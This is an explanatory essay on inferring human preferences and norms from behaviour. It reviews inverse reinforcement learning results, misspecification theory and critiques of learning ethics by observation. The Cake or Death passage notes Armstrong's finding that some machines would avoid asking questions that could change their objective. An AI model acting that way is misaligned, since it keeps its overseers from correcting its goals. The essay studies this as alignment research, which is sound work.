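1. Anyone who has a program for the right planner and reward can produce the owner's policy by adding a short instruction to apply one to the other. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself: K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward) + a small constant.
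2. The "fixed habits" explanation consists of the policy, an instruction to follow it regardless, and a reward of zero. This is only slightly longer than the policy, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. The same goes for the owner who perfectly pursues whatever they do, and for the one who always picks the worst option.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols. An owner who wants to avoid sweets is therefore about as simple as the owner in the last row of the table, who wants to eat them.
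4. The true explanation is probably a good deal longer than the policy, because it also has to specify which of the owner's actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit in its program. Suppose explaining the owner's behaviour by fixed habits adds 100 bits to the description of the policy, and explaining it by the owner's real wishes and weaknesses adds 10,000. The habits explanation then starts out 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable. No observation of behaviour can change this ratio, because both explanations fit the behaviour equally well.

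Mindermann and Armstrong offer the fourth step as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that biases are intricate. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number affected how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about Allais's gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't contain this information about people's biases or what they consider a mistake.

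The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character. It applies to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a reward, in a few symbols. In these languages, the third step is enough to show that simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that it can't derive these from observations alone, and compare this to David Hume's point that no description of what is implies what ought to be.

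### How people do it

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Someone who saw a friend eat sweets from a jar, groan and put the jar on a high shelf would say the friend wants to stop. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people who agree must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

This is a good answer, but it makes the result less alarming. The theorem shows that someone has to supply the assumptions, not that machines can't infer what people want. Nobody seriously believes that the owner always picks the worst option, and a programmer could exclude that explanation in one line. A machine might also learn people's assumptions by studying how they explain each other's behaviour, although treating those explanations as correct would be a normative assumption too.

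The robot could also ask the owner. An answer is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume something about how answers relate to wishes. Mindermann and Armstrong note that even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. Still, it is easy to accept that people usually mean it when they say they regret something, and this assumption counts heavily against the idea that the owner wants nothing or wants to eat sweets.

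Some researchers have tried to explain behaviour without assuming mistakes, by treating biases as efficient shortcuts for a mind with limited time and attention. A bias that seems to cause poor choices in a supermarket might have been the best policy in the environment where people evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that working this out seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness.

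### Writing the mistakes into the model

The most direct way to supply the assumptions is to list the mistakes people are likely to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a Bayesian model that allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting as well as random noise. It distinguishes naive people, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated people, who foresee temptation and plan around it. The model infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their actions.

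In one example, Alice is looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the second branch, and ends up eating there. Her route is inefficient whichever food she prefers, because she never reaches the café and the first branch was closer to where she started. The model can explain her behaviour by treating her as a naive planner. In that case, she prefers the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the second branch.

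The researchers then considered someone who goes to a doughnut shop twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. A model with only random noise infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as an error. The new model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people the researchers asked, 54% chose the café.

The model had to be compared with human judgement because nobody knows what an imaginary person really prefers. The result also weakens the claim that people agree about each other's mistakes, since 50 people who saw the same three walks were almost evenly split. Background information helped in another experiment, where 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before. They rated temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best one for Beth's. Without this information,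 participants more often suggested that Alice didn't know about the closer branch or liked the second one better. Alice may want help resisting temptation if that explains her route, but she needs a map if she didn't know about the closer branch.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Six of the demonstrators were free of noise. One of these planned perfectly, and the other five were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The remaining six demonstrators were noisy versions of the first six.

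A neural network served as the planner. One method trained the network on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the behaviour. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a robot earned by acting on the inferred rewards.

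| Method | All 12 demonstrators | Naive demonstrator | Naive demonstrator with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Assume noisy choice | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Learn both, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
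| Assume near-perfect choice, with exact planning instead of a network | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned inaccurately. With the noiseless naive demonstrator, exact planning earned more reward than any learned planner, even though it ignored temptation. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced reward by more than learning the bias increased it, though they expected better networks to reduce this loss. Exact planning did much worse with noisy demonstrators.

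The fifth row shows Mindermann and Armstrong's problem arising in practice. The learner with no starting assumption found rewards that were almost useless, but it predicted the perfect demonstrator's actions on new grids better than the learner that started from a perfect planner (72.4% against 63.6%). A developer who checked only the predictions would therefore have picked the learner with the worse rewards.

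Both successful methods rely on conditions that may be hard to meet. The first needs thousands of tasks in which someone already knows what the person wants, and these are easy to get only when the people are simulated. The second assumes that people are close to rational, which is doubtful for an owner who gives in on eight evenings out of ten.

### Mistakes that reveal preferences

The behaviour of people with perfect self-control can reveal little about what they enjoy. If they care most about their health, they avoid sweets whether or not they like them. When someone lapses and eats sweets, an observer can at least infer that they like them.

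In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that irrational behaviour often reveals more about a person's reward than rational behaviour does. They created biased demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, making them overestimate the chance of good outcomes, for example, or look only a few steps ahead. They then gave a robot the correct description of the bias and tested how well it could infer the reward. In 20 small random decision problems, every kind of bias except a model of how people perceive gains and losses had at least one setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did.

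In a driving simulation, a robot learned more about what drivers wanted by watching those who planned less far ahead. Each driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them gave the robot about half of the information it needed to identify the reward function.

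These were favourable conditions, since the robot knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was. When it assumed noisy choice instead, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior, like the robot that refills the jar. But even when the robot knew only the type of bias and not its strength, it often did much better than when it assumed noisy choice. The same was true when it knew that the person was short-sighted but assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness.

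People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They prove that what an observer can learn depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can work out which option is best by assuming it is the person's most recent choice, and will be wrong less and less often. But the observer can't in general learn how the other options compare.

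The observer can learn more if the person's choices settle into the noisy-choice pattern with a known λ, because the remaining mistakes carry information about the other options. The observer's average error then shrinks towards zero.

### When the person sees different options

Some behaviour looks like a preference only because the observer knows something that the person doesn't. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who would much rather get coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The only way into the bakery's courtyard is through an unlocked building that looks like an obstacle. The person doesn't realise they can walk through it and goes to the fast-food restaurant, so a robot that knows the building is unlocked concludes that they prefer the restaurant.

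A person may also make a mistake because they lack a concept. Someone who has never heard of a bike lane might stand in one while waiting to cross the road. A robot that assumes they understand bike lanes could infer that they want a bicycle to hit them.

Rane and colleagues tested how well IRL infers preferences from mistaken behaviour, using simulated walkers in three small mazes. In the hardest case, the walker didn't notice the shortcuts, and without them it could reach its preferred goal in only one maze. A standard IRL learner confidently inferred that the walker preferred the other goal, which it had visited twice. A second learner, which also accounted for whether the walker knew about the shortcuts, inferred the preference correctly.

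The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people. In this case 70% identified the right goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. Their judgements correlated more closely with the second learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757). With only four cases, this is weak evidence about how people reason. The second learner also had an easy task, because the researchers had specified that shortcuts were the one thing a walker might overlook. A real person might overlook thousands of things, including financial support they are entitled to.

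Small misunderstandings can be costly. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much a robot can lose by ignoring them:

γ × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² × (mismatch).

The mismatch is the sum of the differences between the true chance of each next state and the chance the person has in mind, for the action where this sum is largest. If the person is wrong by five percentage points about which of two things will happen, the mismatch is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the limit on lost reward is then 9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. Most misunderstandings will reduce the reward by much less.

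A robot can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing between. If the owner took sweets when the fruit bowl was empty, but the robot thinks the bowl was full, the robot will conclude that the owner prefers sweets to fruit. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) reports that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic.

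### How wrong can a behavioural model be?

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the usual models still allow a robot with unlimited data to infer an acceptable reward, using two standards. The weaker standard requires only that the same policies be best under the inferred reward as under the true one. The stricter standard requires that the ranking of all policies be the same under both.

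A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no errors by either standard. By the weaker standard, the noisy-choice model works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes, whatever the reason for their mistakes. If the owner ate sweets on three evenings in ten, the robot would correctly infer that the owner prefers to leave them, even though the lapses come from temptation rather than chance. If the owner ate them on eight, it would infer the opposite. By the stricter standard, the noisy-choice model tolerates only a wrong value of the noise parameter.

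None of these models guarantees that the robot will even identify the best policies correctly if it has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate were surprised by the result for the discount factor, because researchers usually choose it rather arbitrarily.

These results don't distinguish between a small error in the reward and a large one. To do that, the same researchers needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*). Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. The unit is arbitrary, so a large difference may mean nothing, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for eating sweets are almost equal but lead to opposite actions. They therefore remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies and put both reward functions on the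 same scale before comparing them. The distance is 0 when the two functions rank all policies identically, and never more than 1. By this measure, they found that a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the reward.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Under those conditions, a more accurate behavioural model would reliably lead to better inferences. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported the theory.

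Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include having a single reward function that fits the data best, which is rarely the case. Hong and Bhatia leave open whether another, more technical condition usually holds. Their worst cases use biases designed to mislead the learner, and ordinary human biases may do less damage. Still, ordinary temptation was enough to make the robot with the sweet jar get its owner's preference backwards.

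## Whether preferences learned from behaviour amount to ethics

Even if the robot overcomes all of these problems and learns exactly what its owner wants, it may not have learned anything about right and wrong. The owner might, for example, prefer to take a trinket from a local shop without paying for it. Gabriel lists preferences and moral values as separate things a machine could follow. Still, several researchers have proposed IRL as a way to teach machines ethics.

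### Teaching ethics by example

The main alternative is to write the rules down. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) reviews several systems that work this way. One lets a robot reject an order if it can prove from its rules that obeying would be unsafe, but the robot can't reason about anything its programmers left out. Another, MedEthEx, advises on medical dilemmas. It learns from past decisions which duties outweigh which, but people have to supply the list of duties first.

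Behaviour is plentiful, and a robot that learned from it would not need anyone to write down every norm and social convention. Kasenberg (2017), in the blog post *AI Ethics*, sets out this case before criticising it. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, compare the process to how a child picks up the values of its culture. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) criticise IRL in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, but credit it with letting people judge a machine's conduct without first settling whether the machine is conscious, because IRL deals with what the machine does.

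Abel and colleagues treat moral learning as a decision problem. They assume that one true ethical utility function exists and that the machine can't observe it. They make this function part of the hidden state of a POMDP, the kind of model also used to solve assistance games. Demonstrations interpreted by IRL then count as evidence about ethics, as do people's feedback and spoken instructions.

They tested the idea on two toy dilemmas, Burning Room and Cake or Death. In Cake or Death, which Stuart Armstrong devised, the machine hasn't been told whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, killing earns 3 if killing is right, and anything else earns 0. If the machine assigns equal probability to the two, baking earns 0.5 on average and killing earns 1.5, so a machine that had to guess would kill. It would do so whenever it assigned a probability above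 one in four to killing being right. A machine that could find out first would earn 1 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2, so it would ask.

Armstrong showed that some machines would avoid asking questions about their objective. If a machine's objective is a mixture of the utility functions it currently considers possible, an answer changes that objective, and the machine's later choices may look bad by the objective it has now. In Abel and colleagues' version, the objective is fixed and an answer changes only the machine's beliefs about it, so the machine gains nothing by staying ignorant.

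The machine still depends on the person it asks, and will kill if that person says killing is right. The approach assumes that what people say and do is good evidence of what is right.

### Learning from bad examples

Arnold and colleagues challenge this assumption with an example set in a shop. An agent has 50 dollars and wants a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. It can buy the trinket, leave without it, or walk out without paying. The penalty for being caught stealing is 100, and the penalty for each moment in the shop is 0.1, which is small enough to ignore.

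Buying is worth 60 − 30 = 30. If p is the chance of being caught and a caught thief keeps the trinket, stealing is worth 60 − 100p, which is better than buying when p is below 0.3. If the shop takes the trinket back, the threshold falls to about 0.19. Below the threshold, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to steal, and a robot that runs IRL on that agent learns to steal too.

Here IRL has correctly inferred that the person likes trinkets and money and dislikes being caught. The same person pays in any shop where the risk of being caught is high enough. A robot that watched them only in a shop full of cameras would see them pay every time, and couldn't tell whether they would pay in a shop without cameras.

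One reply is to choose better demonstrators, but that takes moral judgement that IRL doesn't supply. Another is to use people's reactions as evidence too, as Russell suggested. The robot would then learn the moral opinions of the people around it. This is better than learning from the behaviour of thieves, but large majorities have held terrible opinions, for example about slavery.

Arnold and colleagues accept that any method of learning morality by observation would go wrong if the examples were bad. They object to IRL in particular because its results are opaque, which makes it hard for someone to correct the robot by talking to it. Kasenberg doubts that even enthusiasts for IRL want robots to learn ethics from observation alone.

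Learning from behaviour is also difficult when examples are missing. A robot can't choose what people do in front of it, so it may never see anything that bears on whether to stab someone, and it shouldn't find out by trying. According to Arnold and colleagues, this is why people have norms, which tell us how to act in situations that nobody should have to experience first. A reward function can also cover new situations, but only if its features include the relevant ones, such as injury to people.

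### Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Many norms depend on earlier events, which a standard reward function leaves out. In Kasenberg's example, whether you have to pay your rent today depends on whether you have already paid it this month.

Arnold and colleagues construct a case with three states, which we can picture as a kitchen, a bedroom and a corridor that is the only way between them. Under one norm, a robot that has been in the kitchen must go into the corridor and then to the bedroom. Under the other, a robot that has been in the bedroom must go into the corridor and then not return to the bedroom. A robot that obeys both norms goes back and forth between the rooms. In the corridor it turns towards the bedroom on one visit and towards the kitchen on the next, although the state, "in the corridor", is the same both times.

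An agent cannot learn the correct sequence of actions from any reward function on these three states. Whatever the rewards are, a Markov decision process has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and Arnold and colleagues point out that any fixed choice in the corridor is wrong half the time. A reward of zero fits the correct sequence, but only because it fits every sequence.

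A robot that actually followed a fixed choice would do even worse. If it always turned towards the kitchen, it would break the first norm every time. If it always turned towards the bedroom, it would break the second norm on every visit but the first. Choosing at random helps a little. Suppose the robot turns towards the bedroom with probability x. In the long run, it arrives from the bedroom on a share x of its visits and is then wrong with probability x. It arrives from the kitchen on the other visits and is then wrong with probability 1 − x. The share of visits on which it breaks a norm is

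x² + (1 − x)²,

which is never less than a half.

The obvious reply is to enlarge the state. If "in the corridor, coming from the kitchen" and "in the corridor, coming from the bedroom" are separate states, an ordinary reward function works. Arnold and colleagues call this "moral splitting", and answer that something other than IRL has to decide which states to split. A year later, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, considered three ways to do it:

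- The designers could add the relevant facts in advance. But knowing which facts a norm depends on is almost the same as knowing the norm, in which case the robot has no need to learn it.
- The designers could put the robot's entire history into the state. But then the robot is never in the same state twice. Even one yes-or-no fact, recorded over 30 steps, allows more than a billion histories.
- The robot could learn what to remember at the same time as it learns the reward. They accept that this might work, perhaps with a neural network that carries information from step to step, but worry that people couldn't interpret the result.

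They dismissed the second option as obviously intractable, but it has since become routine for chatbots. A chatbot's state is the whole text so far, and a reward model can score conversations it has never seen because neural networks generalise from similar ones. Such a model can at least take account of a promise made twenty messages ago. The objection therefore applies only to simple rewards on simple states. The worry about interpretation remains, because it is hard to identify a norm by inspecting the network.

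### Inferring norms instead of rewards

Kasenberg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a robot looks after a sick person. The robot should give care if and only if the person's latest signal was consent. At each step the person gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. The state records three facts: whether the robot gave care on the previous step, whether the person is giving consent now, and whether the person is withdrawing it now.

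In each of 500 trials, an IRL learner watched 30 demonstrations, each 30 steps long, by a robot that followed the norm. The learner then chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in every trial, either giving care without consent or withholding care that the person wanted.

They attribute the failure to missing history, because the state doesn't include the person's current wishes. But the state does include the robot's last action, so a robot could follow the norm from the first signal onwards by obeying each signal and otherwise repeating that action. The learner couldn't find this policy because it attached rewards to the six possible states rather than to actions. In this problem the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, so rewarding states makes the same action best in every state. Always giving care, or never giving it, would be wrong about half the time,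 which matches the experiment's result. The corridor therefore illustrates the problem better than the experiment does.

Their alternative is norm inference, which looks for a rule, rather than a reward, that explains the behaviour. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". The rule for the care robot is that whenever the person gives consent, the robot gives care from the next step until they withdraw it, and whenever they withdraw consent, the robot gives no care until they consent again.

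The method compares candidate rules by their violation cost, which is the smallest number of steps that would have to be deleted from the record for the rest to obey the rule, with later steps counting for less. If a robot kept giving care for three steps after the person said stop, the violation cost would be about 3. The method favours short rules that the demonstrator breaks much less than a robot acting at random would. The comparison with random behaviour excludes rules that are hard to break, such as "always stay in the building" for a robot that can't open the door. The rule determines what the robot has to remember, so nobody has to enlarge the state by hand.

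Searching through possible rules is slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the care problem or compare the two methods on the same task. They tested norm inference on a 4-by-4 grid with a random reward in each cell. The demonstrator had no norm to follow and maximised reward, but one move in five went in a random wrong direction. In many of the 50 trials, a robot that followed the inferred rules earned about as much as the demonstrator. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because the best plan on such a grid is usually to reach a good cell and stay near it, which a short rule can describe.

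Norm inference is just as vulnerable to bad examples. It might infer the rule "always leave without paying" from a careful thief's behaviour. Its advantage is that a person reading the rule would immediately see what was wrong with it.

Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, in which explicit norms limit what the robot may do and rewards guide its choice among the remaining options. They illustrate this with a 3-by-3 grid with two goals, where the goal that is easier to reach is forbidden. A robot with the norm learns to go to the other goal. In the shop, a norm against leaving with unpaid goods would make the robot pay for the trinket even if it had no chance of being caught. The robot could learn such norms from behaviour, or someone could tell it in ordinary language.

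### Intentions, reasons and accountability

People who judge an action usually want to know more than what happened. Arnold and colleagues use the example of someone who opens a fire hydrant. The person may want to save a burning house, or to cool down the neighbourhood children in a heatwave. During a severe drought, the second reason could conflict with emergency limits on water use. A neighbour might also ask whether the person would have done the same on an ordinary day.

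Different actions can also satisfy the same norm. One carer calls a nurse for a patient in pain, while another holds the patient's hand. A robot that compared only their movements would wrongly infer that the carers were following different norms.

Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot working among people must be able to answer questions about its intentions and reasons, and to admit a mistake before it gets worse. A robot asked why it is standing in a queue could say that it learned to stand there by watching others, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work. Arnold and colleagues don't see how inferring preferences from behaviour would let a robot give all of these answers.

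This is partly unfair to IRL. Unlike a copied policy, a reward function lets a robot calculate what it would do in other circumstances. It also lets the robot give simple reasons, such as that it is queuing because queuing leads to a ticket. If the reward has named features, people can check the weights, as they did with PARED when the model's answers became too long.

A reward doesn't provide a justification. If paying the shopkeeper has a reward of 5, the number is the same whether paying matters because the goods belong to the shopkeeper or because the shop has cameras. The difference matters if the cameras break, because only the first reason still applies. An inferred norm has a milder form of the same fault, since "always pay before leaving" specifies what the robot should do but not why.

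### Russell's reply: preferences, not ethics

Russell says he never proposed to teach machines ethics. Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, describes their exchange in *Human-Compatible AI*. Gardels had argued that people have no single conception of the good life for machines to adopt. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field thinks otherwise, and referred him to a passage in *Human Compatible*.

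Russell uses "value" as economists and AI researchers do, to mean roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, so he recommends the word "preferences" to avoid confusion. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and to treat those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. This could require billions of separate models, one for each person on Earth. He thought this was reasonable because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles.

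He also thinks that moral dilemmas are irrelevant. They have good arguments on both sides, unlike the question of whether the human race should survive, and a machine could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe.

The reply answers part of the shop objection. A robot can predict that someone would like to steal a trinket without wanting to steal one itself. But suppose its owner asks it to distract the shopkeeper. The robot can't decide whether to help just by predicting what the owner and the shopkeeper want, because it also needs a rule for what to do when their preferences conflict.

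Russell gives such rules in his remarks to Gardels. He mentions, as a simple example, a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. He also says that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing that person. Both are ethical positions rather than predictions of what anyone prefers.

So the reply narrows the proposal more than it answers the critics. IRL provides facts about what people want, but the ethics is in the rule for acting on those facts, which somebody has to choose. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it means abandoning the idea that a machine can learn right from wrong just by watching people.

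Russell's point about dilemmas also leaves out most of everyday morality. Stealing a trinket is neither a hard case nor a threat to the human race, and a household robot will face situations like that much more often than catastrophes. Calling the target "preferences" doesn't solve the problem of history either. A patient who wants care only after consenting to it has a preference that depends on the past just as much as a norm does.

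### Why people want what they want

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for a machine that serves only one person. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health and beauty. Philosophers call honesty a thick concept because calling someone honest both describes and praises them. "Better" is a thin concept, since it ranks two things without describing either. A utility function only ranks options, so it leaves out the description that a thick concept contains.

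The reason for a behaviour matters when circumstances change. Someone who always takes the stairs may want the exercise or may be afraid of lifts. That reason determines whether a robot choosing a hotel for them should pick one with a gym or one with rooms on the ground floor.

It may also be impossible to compare some values on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. An extra 100 dollars for moving would persuade someone who was indifferent, but this person would probably still be undecided. No utility function can represent that, because it gives each option a number, and either one number is higher or the two are equal. The person's preferences violate completeness,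 one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A machine that assigned the numbers anyway might steer them towards one country before they had made up their minds.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions that involve several values in three steps. The person first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and finally acts on the resulting ranking, which may leave some options unranked against each other.

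Their more basic criticism is that utility theory tells people how to pursue their preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. A thief can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. These critics would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and have everyone concerned negotiate those standards. A good assistant would presumably refuse to help its owner steal.

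A defender of preferences could reply that people's views about assistants are preferences too, and that a machine could learn them in the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that this confuses preferring an answer with judging it by a standard. Someone can judge one answer more honest than another and still prefer the less honest one, so a machine meant to be honest should learn from people's judgments of honesty. This seems right, but the people who negotiate the standards could still agree on unjust ones. The paper offers a research agenda and does not claim to prove any of its theses.

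A related criticism comes from work on machine theory of mind, the attempt to build machines that infer what people think and want. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about many things they never get to show in their behaviour. You can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, even if you have never seen them near one, because you know they want to stay healthy. People want some things for the sake of other things, and a single utility number for each outcome doesn't represent these connections.

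The paper's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome as its value in itself plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine reduces her risk of flu from 20% to 8%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. If the injection has no value to her in itself, being vaccinated is worth (0.20 − 0.08) × 50 = 6. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

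An IRL learner that observes Miriam getting a flu vaccine may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then predict that she would want the vaccine even if she were immune, and it would have no basis for predicting that she would also avoid a friend with flu.

This isn't inevitable, because the value of an action in a Markov decision process already includes the value of what it leads to. A learner whose model included catching flu could therefore attach the reward to that instead. It would still face the same ambiguity as the robot that couldn't tell whether its owner liked the walk to the café or only the coffee. De Font-Reaulx's structure would help the robot resolve this ambiguity by using what it has already learned about the person's other wishes.

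Better predictions of what people want don't settle whether a machine should help them get it. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if they do so only because they wrongly believe it is almost harmless. Similarly, learning that its owner wants a trinket as a present for a sick friend would help a robot suggest other presents, but it wouldn't make stealing the trinket acceptable.

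### Learning what a moral value means

Some researchers have tried to put moral values into the reward function explicitly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means in a particular setting from how much each agent cares about it.

In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower motorway. The scores are negative because they measure time and fuel:

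| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver cares more about efficiency but takes the motorway because it saves so much fuel. An observer who assumed that drivers always follow their most important value would misread the choice.

The method has two stages. In the first, experts compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one is than the other according to a single value, such as sustainability. A neural network learns a separate reward for each value from these ratings. In the second stage, maximum entropy IRL infers from an agent's behaviour the weight the agent gives to each value.

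Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in two settings. One was a fire in a high-rise building, with 1,200 states and two values that could conflict: professionalism, which meant following good practice, such as containing a fire only with the right equipment, and proximity, which meant saving lives above all else. After learning from 10,000 comparisons for each value, the method recovered the weights that six kinds of firefighter gave the two values to within about 0.002. It also predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences.

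The other setting was a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The inferred weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, but some of them were wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
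| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row cares nothing for sustainability, but the method infers that they care about it somewhat. This happens because the driver prefers fast roads, which in this network also tend to use less fuel. The error hardly affects route predictions, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether the driver is acting on principle. More observations of the same roads wouldn't correct it.

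These conditions are favourable because the simulated agents choose by their values, considering other needs only to break ties, and the method assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in a multicultural society. The moral content comes from the experts' ratings in the first stage. IRL contributes only the weights, which describe how much an agent cares about saving lives rather than how much it should care.

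### Learning altruism from two groups

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. Another cook had to walk much further for onions and kept asking for help. The players didn't know that this cook was a computer program. They could help by leaving an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, but this took time and so lost them points.

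In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the researchers had expected it from earlier research on the two groups. But people within each group varied more than the groups differed, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. Women also made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning influenced behaviour too, so culture may not explain the whole difference.

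The researchers then trained a separate IRL agent on each group's first round. The learned reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, with the reward for having onions in one's own pot set at 1. The agents kept this difference in six new kitchen layouts without further training.

For a harder test, the researchers gave the agents a different task, in which an agent could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each step. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. However, the researchers had translated the rewards by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has money". Given that translation, the agent with the larger reward for others could be expected to donate more. No people played the donation game, so the study doesn't show whether the two groups would differ in it.

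The human players' later rounds suggest that such a number is not a fixed value. In the second round, everyone switched to the harder kitchen, and the program helped half of them. Back in the easier kitchen, the players it had helped gave away about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others barely changed. A reward learned from the first round doesn't include this response to being helped. The players may have been grateful, or they may have picked up a norm of sharing. Either way, the right prediction depends on what happened earlier, as it did in the corridor.

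The stakes were also low. Players received the same payment however many soups they made, so generosity cost them points but no money.

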